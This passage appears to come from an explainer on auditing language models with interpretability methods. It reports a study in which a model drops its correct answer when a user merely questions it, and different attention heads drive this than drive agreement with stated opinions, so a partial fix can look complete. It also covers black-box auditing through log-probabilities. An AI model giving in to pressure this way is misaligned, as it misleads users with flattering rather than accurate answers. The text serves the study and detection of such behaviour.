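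An audit can also catch one form of a behaviour and miss another. Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a user who said only "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Only four of the ten most important early heads were the same as when the user stated an opinion. Several of the others seemed to suppress the model's original correct answer instead of promoting the user's. An auditor who had disabled only the heads that carry stated opinions might wrongly conclude that the model no longer gave in to pressure.

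Most of these methods, including gradients, LRP and patching, require access to the model's internals, so they can't be used on a model that is available only through a company's website. If the service reports log-probabilities for both the target and the foil, the auditor can replace one word at a time instead of using contrastive erasure, and record how the difference between the two log-probabilities changes. This covers the first four steps of the audit but not the search for a mechanism.
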